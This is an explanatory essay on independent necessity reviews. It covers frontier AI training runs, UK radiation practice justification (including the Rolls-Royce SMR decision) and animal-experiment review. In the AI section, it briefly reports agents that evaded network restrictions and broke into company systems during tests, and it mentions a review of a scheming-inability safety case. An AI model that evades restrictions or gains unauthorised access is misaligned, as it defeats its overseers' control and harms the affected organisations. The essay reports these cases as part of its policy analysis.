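# Independent review of whether risky AI training or deployment is necessary

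## What a necessity review asks

In a necessity review, the reviewer assesses whether a risky activity should take place at all, given its purpose and the alternatives. This differs from a safety review, in which the reviewer takes the activity as given and checks whether the operator controls its risks to a set standard. Public bodies have carried out necessity reviews, under various names, of radiation, animal experiments, pathogen research, hazardous chemicals and gas pipelines. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it applies mainly to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

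Suppose a company asks a regulator for permission to carry out a training run, the computation that produces an AI model or makes it more capable. In the language of such reviews the company is the applicant. It expects the new model, its most capable yet, to find new antibiotics, and it values the drugs at $200 million. Three reviewers read the application. (All the figures are invented.)

The first reviewer applies a standard that allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident. The company will train on isolated computers, test the model for dangerous abilities at fixed points and halt the run if it finds any. The reviewer estimates the remaining chance at 1 in 2,000, so the run passes.

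The second reviewer compares the run's expected harm with the benefit it adds. An accident would do about $100 billion of damage, so a 1 in 2,000 chance of one amounts to an expected harm of $50 million. The drugs found with the new model would bring patients $200 million of benefit, but they would get $170 million of that without the run, because other companies would find most of the same drugs with existing models. The run fails the review because it adds only $30 million of benefit, which is less than the expected harm.

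The third reviewer looks for a less risky way to discover the same drugs and finds one. A narrow model, trained only to predict which chemicals kill bacteria, would discover all of them with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, or $1 million of expected harm. The run therefore fails this review too. It would fail even if no other company were looking for antibiotics, although the second reviewer would then have approved it because its $200 million benefit would exceed its $50 million of expected harm.

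A safety review checks the accident risk against a standard, and a necessity review covers the other two exercises. Comparing the $50 million with the $30 million is harm-benefit weighing, which reviewers do in numbers or by judgement. A finding that an activity's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms is called justification. Looking for options like the narrow model is the alternatives test, which an activity passes only if no less harmful way of getting the same benefit is available.

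The $170 million is part of the baseline, which is what would happen if the reviewer refused the activity. The reviewer counts only how much the activity would change harms and benefits from that baseline. Here the baseline weakened the applicant's case, but it can also help. If a rival would carry out an equally dangerous run whatever the reviewer decided, a refusal would prevent little harm, and the applicant could argue that most of the $50 million belongs in the baseline too. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that an AI company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

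Real applications do not come with figures this neat, so the burden of proof matters. It determines whether the applicant or the objectors lose if the evidence is insufficient. Had nobody been able to estimate the accident risk, the run would have gone ahead only if the objectors, rather than the applicant, bore the burden.

Under current proposals for checking AI companies, reviewers would assess safety. The auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would establish whether companies develop AI "safely and securely", and the licensed bodies in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would verify that an AI tool meets specified requirements.

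### Three claims in one word

An applicant who calls a training run necessary claims that its aim is worth pursuing, that no less harmful means would achieve it, and that the run is no larger than the aim requires. Any of these claims can be false even if the other two are true. For example, an applicant might propose training a general model to find new antibiotics. The aim is clearly worthwhile, but a narrow model may be able to achieve it. Even if the work requires a general model, one trained with a tenth of the computing power might be sufficient.

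European data protection law takes such claims in a fixed order. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU institutions on laws that would let someone collect or use personal data, and the EDPS's *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) is a checklist for the officials who draft them. They describe the measure, identify the rights it limits, define its objective, and then choose the option that is effective and least intrusive. Only a measure that survives this goes on to a weighing of its advantages against the damage to people's rights. The EU's Court of Justice has struck out measures at the earlier stage and never reached the weighing. A large benefit therefore cannot rescue a measure if a gentler one would do the job. The burden of proof is on the proposer: officials should not propose a measure that they have not proved necessary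 unless they first modify it. (EU lawyers keep the word "necessity" for the choice of means and call the weighing "proportionality". A necessity review covers both.)

Scale can be considered at either stage. The EDPS says, for example, that whether a surveillance law should cover every crime or only serious ones can be a question of necessity or of proportionality. Its later one-page guide (EDPS, 2020) divides scale into how many people a measure affects, what data it collects and for how long, and how precise a picture of private life it gives. For a training run, the counterparts would be the amount of computing, the breadth of the model's abilities and the number of people who can use it.

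The way the applicant words the aim affects whether the reviewer can consider alternatives. A reviewer can compare several routes to "new antibiotics", but if the aim is "the most capable model in the world", only the proposed run will achieve it, and there are no alternatives to compare. The EDPS asks officials to state the objective in enough detail for someone to test the measure against it, and a reviewer of AI projects would have to require the same.

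Norwegian regulators have used an alternatives test to refuse drugs. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) traces the history of the "need clause", which Norway wrote into its law in 1938 and brought into force in 1941. Manufacturers now had to show both that a drug worked and that it met a need that medicines already on sale did not, or met one better, for instance at a lower price. Norway had registered three cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, by 1971, but by 1979 it had turned down at least ten more for lack of need. A new cephalosporin had to have significant advantages over every other antibiotic on the market, and the agency's experts usually thought that penicillin or another older drug was the better choice. They worried that doctors would overuse the new drugs, which would lead to resistant bacteria.

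The clause kept the market small, but it is hard to tell by how much. A 1986–87 survey counted about 2,000 brands in Norway and 11,000 in Germany. But the other Nordic countries also had short lists and, as Hobæk and Lie note, no similar legislation.

The alternatives test can also settle a case in which experts disagree about the harm. Hormone pregnancy tests were drugs that women took to find out whether they were pregnant. Some researchers suspected them of causing birth defects, and regulators in different countries read the evidence differently. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* attributes early action by Norway and some other countries to a shared view that the drugs were unnecessary. A non-invasive test existed, so regulators could take the drugs off the market without harming patients. On that reasoning, nobody had to prove that the drugs caused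 birth defects before regulators acted. But the argument requires a substitute that does the same job. Unlike a pregnancy test, a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer can always name one for which the substitute works badly.

Medical researchers face a similar test before they enrol volunteers. *The Belmont Report*, the US government's 1979 statement of research ethics, directs review committees to consider whether a study needs human subjects at all.

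### Training, deployment and harm before release

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its basic capabilities by learning from a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Each of these computations is called a training run. Deployment means putting the model to use, inside or outside the developer's organisation, and it often begins before a public launch. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public; OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months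 before its release.

Staff already use the internal model for real work during this period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists uses such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the developer's own infrastructure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out the use of models to design and train their successors. Such a model could be stolen, an employee could misuse it, or it could act in ways its developer did not intend.

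That last possibility occurred in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

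A review that begins at public release would have come too late for all of these cases. The agents did their damage through tools and network access, so the cases don't show that pretraining itself is dangerous. The main reason to review a pretraining run in advance is what the finished model could do in the months before anyone outside the company sees it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has partly accepted this. UA.News reports that in an essay of 30 November 2026, he proposed that US law should require companies to assess risks before each training run and again before internal use. His proposal covers risk but not whether the run is worth doing.

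### Powers and independence

Reviewers who conclude that an activity is unnecessary may have the power to advise against it, attach conditions to it, or refuse it. Advice works only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that advisory panels can raise awareness and still change nothing if their findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

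Conditions allow an activity but limit it. When manufacturers applied in 1946 to sell penicillin in new forms such as cough drops, the Norwegian authorities at first refused because they feared bacterial resistance. They later gave in, but limited each patient to a single, non-renewable prescription. A refusal can be close to a condition, as when one rejection for "no need" included an offer to reconsider if the company cut its price.

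A power to refuse does little good if nobody uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Independence is likewise several things, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

- **Who appoints.** Whoever chooses the reviewers can choose agreeable ones, and whoever can dismiss them can do so after an unwelcome decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop a training run to a person who does not report to the company's chief executive and whom the company cannot dismiss.
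- **Who pays.** The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen took millions from the energy company Enron and signed its books, and neither firm survived. A bank supervisor draws a salary from the state or from a levy on all banks, so no single bank can cut it off.
- **Who prepares the evidence.** Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft.
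- **Who can overrule.** A minister, a court or a board may be able to reverse the decision, and so may the applicant's own chief executive if the reviewer works under contract.

Evidence is probably the hardest of these to get right for AI, because developers hold most of the data and much of the expertise. California's frontier AI law, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. Outside review does help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case, a written argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers. The reviewers expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest in what developers write about themselves,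 although the document they reviewed was still drafted by the developer.

It also matters whom a reviewer is independent from. Norway's drug authority kept its distance from the industry, and from 1965 it banned personal meetings between companies and board members. But it had little independence from Karl Evang, the health director from 1938 to 1972, who appointed the expert council and for decades led its discussions of each drug. Companies could not appeal the substance of a decision. When critics objected in 1964, Evang replied that the board already had the country's best medical knowledge and that nobody was qualified to overrule it.

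### What to ask of any review

Reviews in different fields can be compared by asking who decides, what triggers a review, what counts as a benefit, who must prove what, and how often the reviewers say no.

The trigger for review deserves more attention than it usually gets, because activities outside it are never reviewed. Norway's approval rules covered factory-made drugs, but medicines that pharmacists mixed themselves came under a separate law with no approval step. An AI rule could base the trigger on the model or on how it is used. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* takes the second approach. For example, a company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening might warrant review. A necessity review of training could not be triggered by use, because nobody has used the model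 at that point.

Benefit can mean better health, new knowledge, lower prices or simply that customers will pay. Norwegian law never defined "need", and Hobæk and Lie think this served the authorities well, because they could act against antibiotic resistance before anyone had proved the danger. But it also meant that neither companies nor the public could see how the authorities judged need. A proposal to drop the need clause in the 1964 revision of the law criticized "purely discretionary judgments". Both assessments seem fair. Different parties can also bear the burden of proof on different points. For example, an applicant might have to show a benefit, while objectors have to show that an alternative exists.

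The usual measure of refusals is the approval rate, the share of decided applications that a body approves, with or without conditions. A strict body can have a high approval rate because companies that expect a refusal may never apply. The rate also can't be calculated from the number of refusals alone. Hobæk and Lie report that lack of need could account for more than half of a year's drug rejections in Norway, which shows that the need clause affected decisions but not what share of all applications failed. A rejection there did not make a drug wholly unavailable, since a doctor could still obtain an unregistered medicine for a particular patient through a simple application, and many did.

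## Radiation: justifying a practice before asking whether it is safe

In radiation protection, a necessity review comes before a safety review. This order comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose advice underlies most countries' radiation laws. The ICRP set out its current system in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103).

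The system has three principles. Under the first, justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm", as quoted by ICRPaedia, the commission's online guide. The second, optimisation, requires keeping the chance of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose as low as is reasonable, given economic and social factors. The third limits the dose one person may receive from regulated sources, excluding medical treatment. Under Publication 103, optimisation is meant for activities that have already been justified, so an operator cannot defend an unjustified use of radiation by making it as safe as possible.

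Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), which reflect the likely effect on the body. The UK limits doses to 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources, which do not count towards these limits. Defra, the UK's environment department, gives these figures in its decision on a Rolls-Royce reactor under *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2026).

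### Why a low dose is not enough

Defra assumes that any exposure to radiation, including a dose within the limit, can slightly raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Even a small dose therefore needs a benefit to justify it.

In the mid-twentieth century, many shoe shops had an X-ray machine that showed customers their feet inside new shoes. Suppose a modern version gave a child 0.01 mSv (an invented figure), a hundredth of the yearly limit for the public. The machine would pass a safety review based on that limit. But a shop assistant can check the fit by pressing a thumb on the toe of the shoe, so the machine would add almost no benefit, and even this tiny dose would be unjustified.

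UK law bans some uses of radiation outright on similar grounds. The government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), explains that nobody may deliberately add radioactive substances to toys or personal ornaments, or import or export such goods. The ban has no exception for small doses. For ornaments, it is aimed at articles whose radioactivity is only decorative. Watches that glow with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, are on the government's list of existing practices. Their glow helps people tell the time in the dark, while a glowing pendant might give its owner the same dose only for decoration.

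### Who applies and who decides

Article 19 of *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* requires EU member states to justify new classes of practice before adopting them. A practice is a planned activity that can increase people's exposure to radiation. The UK already had this requirement in *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, which it amended in 2018 to match the directive and kept after leaving the EU. Under these regulations, nobody may carry out a new class of practice until the government has found that its benefit to individuals or society outweighs its "health detriment", meaning the length and quality of life that a population loses through exposure. Classes of practice that were lawfully under way in the UK before 6 February 2018 count as existing and can continue without a new decision.

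Anyone can apply, and there is no fee. The applicant for a new class of practice carries the burden of proof and must supply enough information for a decision, including an appraisal of the economic, social, environmental and health effects and of the eventual waste. The guidance advises applying before spending significant sums. This has not always happened. British Nuclear Fuels had already built its plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel when ministers decided, in October 2001, whether making the fuel was justified. It had received permission in 1999 to test the plant with uranium alone.

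Critics can also use the procedure by asking for a review of an existing practice when new and important evidence appears. In 2006 Greenpeace submitted an application about the transport of spent nuclear fuel by road and rail. The Department for Transport ruled in 2007 that this transport was an existing practice.

A minister in the UK government or a devolved one decides whether a new practice is justified. For new reactors, this is the UK's Secretary of State for the environment. The minister must first consult the nuclear, health and safety, food and environmental regulators, and may also consult the public or hold an inquiry. A decision that the practice is justified takes effect through legislation, and for reactors both Houses of Parliament must approve that legislation.

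The decision covers a class of practice because the main benefits and harms of a reactor design, for example, are much the same wherever a company builds it. The effects on a particular river or village come up later, when the company seeks planning permission, environmental permits and a nuclear site licence. According to the guidance, a single decision for all nuclear designs is unlikely because their benefits and harms can differ so much. In medicine, a doctor or other qualified practitioner must also justify each patient's exposure.

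A government that approves a class of activity does not have to decide how many times companies may repeat it. Defra put no limit on the number of Rolls-Royce reactors at one site, reasoning that more units would simply scale up the benefits and harms of one. But the benefit of another reactor depends on how much electricity the country still needs, so the tenth could be worth less than the first while producing just as much waste. A regulator who approved AI training runs by class would have the same problem.

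### The Rolls-Royce reactor

The Rolls-Royce SMR, or small modular reactor, is a pressurised water reactor that its makers intend to build largely from factory-made parts. At 470 megawatts, it is large for an SMR. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for justification of the design in July 2024. Defra consulted the public from October to December 2025 and received 50 responses. Kraev (2026) reported the government's approval on 13 March 2026 in *UK Government Grants Nuclear Justification For Rolls-Royce SMR Design*.

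The main benefit the association claimed was low-carbon electricity. It cited a United Nations estimate of 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over a nuclear plant's life. Defra accepted this as a major benefit because the UK has a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 and may need more than two and a half times as much electricity by then. It also counted as benefits a steady supply when wind and solar output falls, and up to 3,000 jobs on site at the peak of construction. It could not say what the electricity would cost.

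The harms were harder to estimate because the design was unfinished. The application assumed that workers would receive an average dose of at most 10 mSv a year, half the legal limit. For the people most exposed outside the plant, it assumed 0.3 mSv a year, the UK's ceiling for a new nuclear facility. Defra concluded that the harm to health would be "very limited", partly because regulators would hold the plant to these levels.

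The necessity review therefore relied on a safety review that had not yet happened. This is reasonable for a pressurised water reactor, since regulators have long enforced dose limits at such plants. But if a reviewer can assume that regulators will keep the harm small, almost any real benefit will outweigh it. A reviewer of a frontier training run could not make the same assumption, because AI has no agreed unit of harm and no legal limit expressed in one.

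Defra treated accidents in a similar way. It cited a 2017 study that put the cost of a large nuclear accident in the UK at tens of billions of pounds, but it gave no probability for such an accident, so it had no figure for the expected harm. It described the safeguards, such as four independent cooling systems and control rods that fall into the core if the power fails, and judged the risk to be low. The guidance permits this kind of judgement. It states that weighing benefits against harms will usually be subjective, and that methods for putting a price on radiation doses are not universally accepted.

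The decision has to account for waste, because the ICRP regards waste as part of the practice that produces it. The reactor would discharge about ten tonnes of spent fuel every 18 months and would create more high-level waste per unit of energy than the UK's large reactors. The UK plans to bury such waste deep underground but has not chosen a site. Several respondents objected to this. Defra replied that the fuel could be stored safely for decades and that any future burial site would have to meet safety rules. It called the harm from waste "small and acceptable", although it could not assess how the reactor's waste would affect a burial site, because none existed.

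### No test of alternatives

The guidance does not require an application for a new class to include a comparison with other practices that deliver the same or similar benefits, so the applicant did not have to show that other energy sources would be worse. Defra compared the reactor's emissions with those of other sources, and found that nuclear power's lifetime emissions were similar to those of renewables and far below those of fossil fuels. But this only established how large the benefit was. Defra did not ask whether the country could get the same low-carbon electricity without radioactive waste, for example from more wind farms and storage. Its public consultation also excluded wider nuclear energy policy.

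UK law requires weighing a new practice's benefits against its harms, but not comparing it with alternatives. Defra also did not estimate a baseline, meaning how much low-carbon power the UK would have if it refused the reactor.

A person may ask for a review of an existing practice if new evidence appears about other technologies with the same objective. It is odd to consider alternatives only at that stage, because companies have already built plants and trained staff, and a refusal would cost much more.

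### How often the government refuses

Few applications reach a decision on justification. The *Justification Application Centre Register* (2014), which officials later extended, has 26 entries from 2004 to 2024. Ministers found four practices justified: three reactor designs and the use of X-rays to assess people's age when it is disputed. They refused one, a smart gas meter that measured the flow with a radioactive source. Including the Rolls-Royce decision, five of the six decisions were approvals.

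Applicants withdrew seven other applications. The register does not record why, so the number who expected a refusal is unknown. In another seven cases, officials decided that the practice was an existing one, so it did not need a full review. One of these was a "safety toaster" with a smoke detector. In the remaining entries, either officials decided that the practice was not an existing one or no outcome was recorded.

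*Decisions determined before JoPIIRR came to force in 2004*, a list of ten earlier cases, has nine approvals and one refusal. The refusal came in 1995, when the pollution inspectorate rejected radioactive attachments for lightning conductors, and a programme to dispose of them followed. Neither list includes a refusal of a nuclear power station. Gas meters and lightning conductors both work without radioactive parts, which may explain why the radioactive versions were easier to turn down.

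### The promoter as judge

Ministers who decide on reactors belong to a government that may want to build them. This conflict was clearest in 2010, when the Energy Secretary approved two designs, the EPR and the AP1000. Hansard's *Wednesday 17th November 2010* (2010) records that he did so as "justifying authority", the official name for the decision-maker. His department was also responsible for energy policy, and he declined to hold a public inquiry into either design. His successor, Ed Davey, approved a third, Hitachi's UK ABWR, in December 2014.

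To address this problem, government guidance requires a minister whose department promotes or uses a practice to leave the decision to another minister. Defra took over decisions on nuclear power in 2020. Immigration cases show a similar change. In 2001 the Home Secretary approved the Home Office's own plan to use X-ray and gamma-ray scanners to find hidden people. When the Home Office applied to use X-rays for age assessment in 2022, the Ministry of Justice made the decision.

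This separates departments but leaves the decision inside the government. The government awarded the Rolls-Royce project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021. According to the *Small modular reactor programme technology partner contract accounting officer assessment 2026* (2026), it chose the company as preferred bidder for its reactor programme in June 2025, nine months before Defra ruled on whether the design was justified. A refusal would have blocked another minister's flagship project. Defra had also said it expected to consult the public on its proposed decision, but it dropped the plan because it considered the evidence so clear that another consultation would serve no useful purpose.

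None of this shows that Defra reached the wrong answer, and ministers sometimes refuse things that could serve their own policies. The energy department turned down the radioactive gas meter in 2013 while it was running the national smart meter programme, although the programme could use other meters. There is also a good argument for leaving the choice to a minister, because how much a country should value low-carbon power or jobs is a political question, and voters can remove a minister but not a panel of experts.

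The process is weaker at testing the evidence for benefits. The regulators whom Defra must consult specialise in safety, health, food and the environment, so they are well placed to challenge an applicant's account of the harms, but none of them is responsible for checking whether the claimed benefits to the energy supply are real. An independent body could do that and still leave the final decision to the minister.

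### Plans to simplify the reviews

The newest applications go beyond conventional reactors. In 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association submitted one on behalf of the company newcleo for a reactor cooled with liquid lead. By December 2025 the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) also listed applications for a fusion machine and for a Home Office plan to X-ray lorry cabs at ports with the drivers inside.

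For conventional reactors, the government wants fewer separate decisions. In November 2025 a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister published its proposals for faster nuclear regulation in Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). According to the lawyers Truman and McCormack in *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, the taskforce recommended that the environment secretary justify all light water reactors that use uranium oxide fuel in a single decision. These include the EPR, the AP1000, the UK ABWR and the Rolls-Royce design. The taskforce also wanted a law under which planning permission, a site licence or the second stage of the regulators' generic design assessment would automatically count as justification.

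There are good reasons to make a single decision for light water reactors. Ministers have approved all four designs submitted under the 2004 regulations, after reviews that took about 10 to 28 months. The government's list of existing practices already includes "pressurised and boiling water power stations", the two main kinds of light water reactor. About a fifth of those who responded on the Rolls-Royce design thought it was an existing practice for this or a similar reason. Defra disagreed because the UK had no small modular reactors operating and the design differed from that of large reactors.

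Automatic justification would be a bigger change. The design assessment and the site licence are safety reviews, so a reactor can pass both without anyone asking whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Planning decisions do take account of benefits, but for a particular project and under different rules. In *A challenge to the whole industry*, the Nuclear Industry Association welcomed the idea of ending justification as a separate process.

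The government has so far chosen a middle course. It agreed with the aim of the recommendation and plans to work with Great British Energy – Nuclear, the state-owned company that runs its reactor programme, on one application for all light water reactors. It will then simplify the route for other reactor types. Truman and McCormack note that it has not ruled out changing the law if this does not go far enough. The plan would keep the review, but a minister would be deciding on an application from a state-owned company.

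## Animal experiments: weighing each project

Under Europe's rules for animal experiments, researchers need approval for each project, and the reviewer looks for alternatives as well as weighing harm against benefit. By contrast, when UK ministers justify a reactor design, their decision covers every site, and they need not consider whether wind farms could generate the electricity instead.

The search for alternatives follows the "three Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means answering the question without live animals, for example with cell cultures, computer models or human volunteers. Reduction means using as few animals as the question allows. Refinement means making each animal suffer less, for example by giving it better painkillers or ending the experiment at the first signs of illness. These aims can conflict. Using ten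 animals twice instead of twenty animals once reduces the number but makes each one suffer more.

The three Rs don't show whether an experiment is worth doing. A study of a trivial question could satisfy all three if it used the fewest possible animals and the gentlest possible methods, and if no cell culture could answer the question. Reviewers therefore also need to weigh the harm to the animals against the study's expected benefit.

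### One application under EU law

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new compound limits brain damage after a stroke. It plans to block an artery in the brains of 80 rats, treat half of them and examine all the brains a week later. (The project is invented.)

Under Article 36, the laboratory may not start until a public authority has evaluated the project favourably and authorised it. Under Article 37, the application describes the project and usually includes a summary for the public. The project must serve one of the purposes the directive lists, which include basic research, disease research and environmental protection. The stroke study qualifies easily, as almost any serious scientific project would.

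The authority would next consider the alternatives. Article 4 requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. Article 13 forbids an animal procedure if EU law already recognises another method of getting the result. No such method reproduces a stroke in a whole brain, so the authority would then compare animal procedures. Article 13 favours those that use the fewest animals, involve species less able to suffer, cause the least pain and are most likely to give a satisfactory result. The authority might ask whether 50 rats would be enough.

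Article 15 sorts procedures into four severity classes: mild, moderate, severe and "non-recovery", in which the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The class depends on the worst effect that any one animal is likely to suffer after all suitable refinements, so one rat likely to be in agony would determine the class even if the other 79 were comfortable. The stroke surgery might be moderate if the rats recovered well with painkillers, and severe if it left them badly disabled. Article 15 also bars procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, although a safeguard clause lets governments make provisional exceptions.

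In the harm-benefit weighing under Article 38, the authority decides whether the expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals, taking ethical considerations into account, and whether it may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. Many compounds that protected rats' brains have failed in stroke patients, so the authority would want to know why this one is more promising. The directive defines the severity classes and gives examples of each, but has no scale for benefit.

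Article 41 gives the authority 40 working days to decide, which it can extend once by 15 if the project is complex. This period starts only when the application is complete, so there can be long exchanges beforehand. An authorisation lasts at most five years. In 2025 Germany's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, complained that bureaucracy, "massive" delays and legal uncertainty were holding up research without any gain for animal welfare. Tierversuche verstehen, a German initiative that defends animal research, cites the statement.

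After some projects end, the authority assesses them retrospectively under Article 39. It checks whether the project achieved its objectives, how much harm the animals suffered and what others could learn about applying the three Rs. The European Union requires this assessment for all projects that use primates or involve severe procedures, and governments can exempt a project only if all its procedures are mild or non-recovery. The authority does not have to find out whether anyone benefited. It would struggle to do so for the stroke study, because a drug takes many years to reach patients.

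### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires separate Home Office licences for the researcher, the premises and the project, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The ethics of research involving animals* explains. The necessity review takes place at the project stage, when the likely benefits must outweigh the harm to the animals. According to *The ethics of animal research* (2025), applicants must also show that they have applied the three Rs as far as possible. The UK amended the Act to match the EU directive and kept the changes after leaving the EU, so its project evaluation has the same main parts as the one under Article 38.

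American law leaves the decision to the institution that wants to do the research. Each university or company appoints its own animal care and use committee, which must include a vet and someone from outside the institution. Under the federal Animal Welfare Act, the committee checks that the researcher has considered alternatives to painful procedures, will limit pain, has a reason for the species and number of animals, and is not needlessly repeating earlier work. The Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research, but similar rules apply to them if the federal government funds the work.

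Neither set of rules requires a committee to find that a project's benefits outweigh its harms before approving it. Government principles for funded research call for "due consideration" of a procedure's relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society, and under the official guide to laboratory animal care, committees should weigh a study's aims against animal welfare in some difficult cases. American committees may therefore consider benefit, but they can lawfully approve a project without formally weighing it against harm. One defence of this arrangement is that funding bodies have already judged the science, but they judge whether a project deserves money more than its competitors, not whether it is worth the animals' suffering.

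### Bateson's cube

The ethologist Patrick Bateson published *When to experiment on animals* (Bateson, 1986) while Parliament was debating the 1986 Act. It compares weighing suffering against the importance of research to buying shoes. A shopper has an upper limit on price and a lower limit on quality, but each limit depends on the other, so someone who has to pay more expects better shoes. Reviewers could likewise accept more suffering for more important research.

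Bateson drew this as a cube with three axes: the animals' suffering, the quality of the research and the probability of a medically important result. Each project is a point in the cube. Reviewers should refuse projects in the opaque part, where suffering is high and quality or the chance of benefit is low, and permit the rest.

Suppose two teams apply to experiment on rats. The first wants to test a drug for spinal injuries. The rats will have surgery under anaesthetic and painkillers afterwards, so their suffering will be moderate. The team will assign the rats to groups at random, and the people who score their recovery will not know which rats received the drug. The drug has already protected human nerve cells in a dish, and a hospital is ready to try it on patients. The project passes because it is well designed and has a good chance of helping people.

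The other team wants to study how an infection damages the organs, and plans to let the rats become gravely ill. Its design is just as careful. But earlier rat studies of this infection have failed to predict what happens in patients, so a medical benefit is unlikely. The project fails because a careful design does not make up for severe suffering when a benefit is so unlikely. It might pass if the team killed the rats painlessly at the first signs of illness and could still answer its question. Even a small chance of benefit could then be enough.

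The cube shows reviewers which considerations to weigh against each other, but not how much weight to give each. Its axes have no common unit, so reviewers who agree on the principle may still disagree about a project near the boundary. The cube also covers the likelihood of an important result, but not how important that result would be, so a cure for a common cancer could occupy the same point as a better treatment for a rare skin disease.

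Bateson expected experts to reach a reasonable consensus on what counts as low, intermediate and high suffering in a particular species. He trusted grant committees to judge the quality of research, but thought the public would be reassured if a non-scientist with an interest in animal welfare could observe them. He wanted a group representing both scientists and animal welfare organisations to make the final decision.

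### How consistently reviewers decide

The same project may pass or fail depending on who reviews it. Plous and Herzog tested this in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001), using 150 research protocols, three from each of 50 American committees. After each committee had decided on its protocols, a second committee reviewed them. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and the second committee approved most of the protocols that the first had turned down.

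Two committees can agree on most protocols even if their decisions are unrelated. If each approved 90% of protocols at random, they would agree on 82%, with both approving 81% and both rejecting 1%. But they would rarely reject the same projects, and review exists largely to identify projects that should be rejected.

Reviewers also judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. The study is 25 years old, and American committees do not have to weigh benefit, so it is weak evidence about European authorities today. But European authorities must also judge a project's future benefit, which seems more likely to increase disagreement than to reduce it.

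Reviewers may also overestimate an experiment's benefit if they assume it is well designed. Published animal studies often don't report basic precautions against bias, such as assigning animals to groups at random, and those that don't tend to show inflated treatment effects.

German authorities rarely refuse permission for animal experiments. Ärzte gegen Tierversuche's *ÄgT-Journal 2/2026* (2026) puts the approval rate at over 99%. The group ("Doctors Against Animal Experiments") campaigns to abolish all such experiments and has an interest in showing that the review is weak, though a high approval rate alone would not prove that. In August 2026, a Cologne court upheld a refusal against a malaria researcher from Bonn who wanted to sew mice together, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Professorin will Mäuse aneinander nähen*.

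Finished experiments look less favourable in retrospect than the approval rate suggests. PRINTEGER's *Ethical review process*, from a European project on research integrity, describes a study in which researchers at Bristol applied Bateson's cube to animal studies of six medical treatments, published between 1967 and 2005. An expert panel most often rated the harm to the animals as severe. All the studies were of poor quality. After comparing the harms with the benefits to patients, the researchers found that fewer than 7% of the studies would have been permissible.

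These were not official assessments under Article 39, and the experiments predate the directive. The six treatments were not a random sample either, because an earlier team had picked ones whose effects on patients were already clear. It is also harsh to judge experiments in hindsight, since one can be worth trying and still produce nothing useful. But a reviewer could have spotted the poor quality in advance.

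### Research without a known use

Bateson's third axis is hardest to apply to basic research, in which scientists look for an explanation rather than a treatment. *Harm-benefit analysis*, a guide from the British animal welfare charity RSPCA, notes that benefit is difficult to predict when results have no immediate application and a project is one step in a long programme. People outside the field may also struggle to judge whether the research is good or necessary. General-purpose AI models raise a similar problem, because nobody knows all their uses in advance.

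Defenders of basic research reply that this uncertainty is unavoidable. A scientist who could describe the benefits in advance would already know the results. Medicine also depends on discoveries that nobody made with a treatment in mind, and Bateson thought the most promising approach was to support work likely to reveal fundamental principles. But he accepted that many people would be deeply unhappy about animals suffering for an uncertain benefit, so he included the probability of benefit in the cube.

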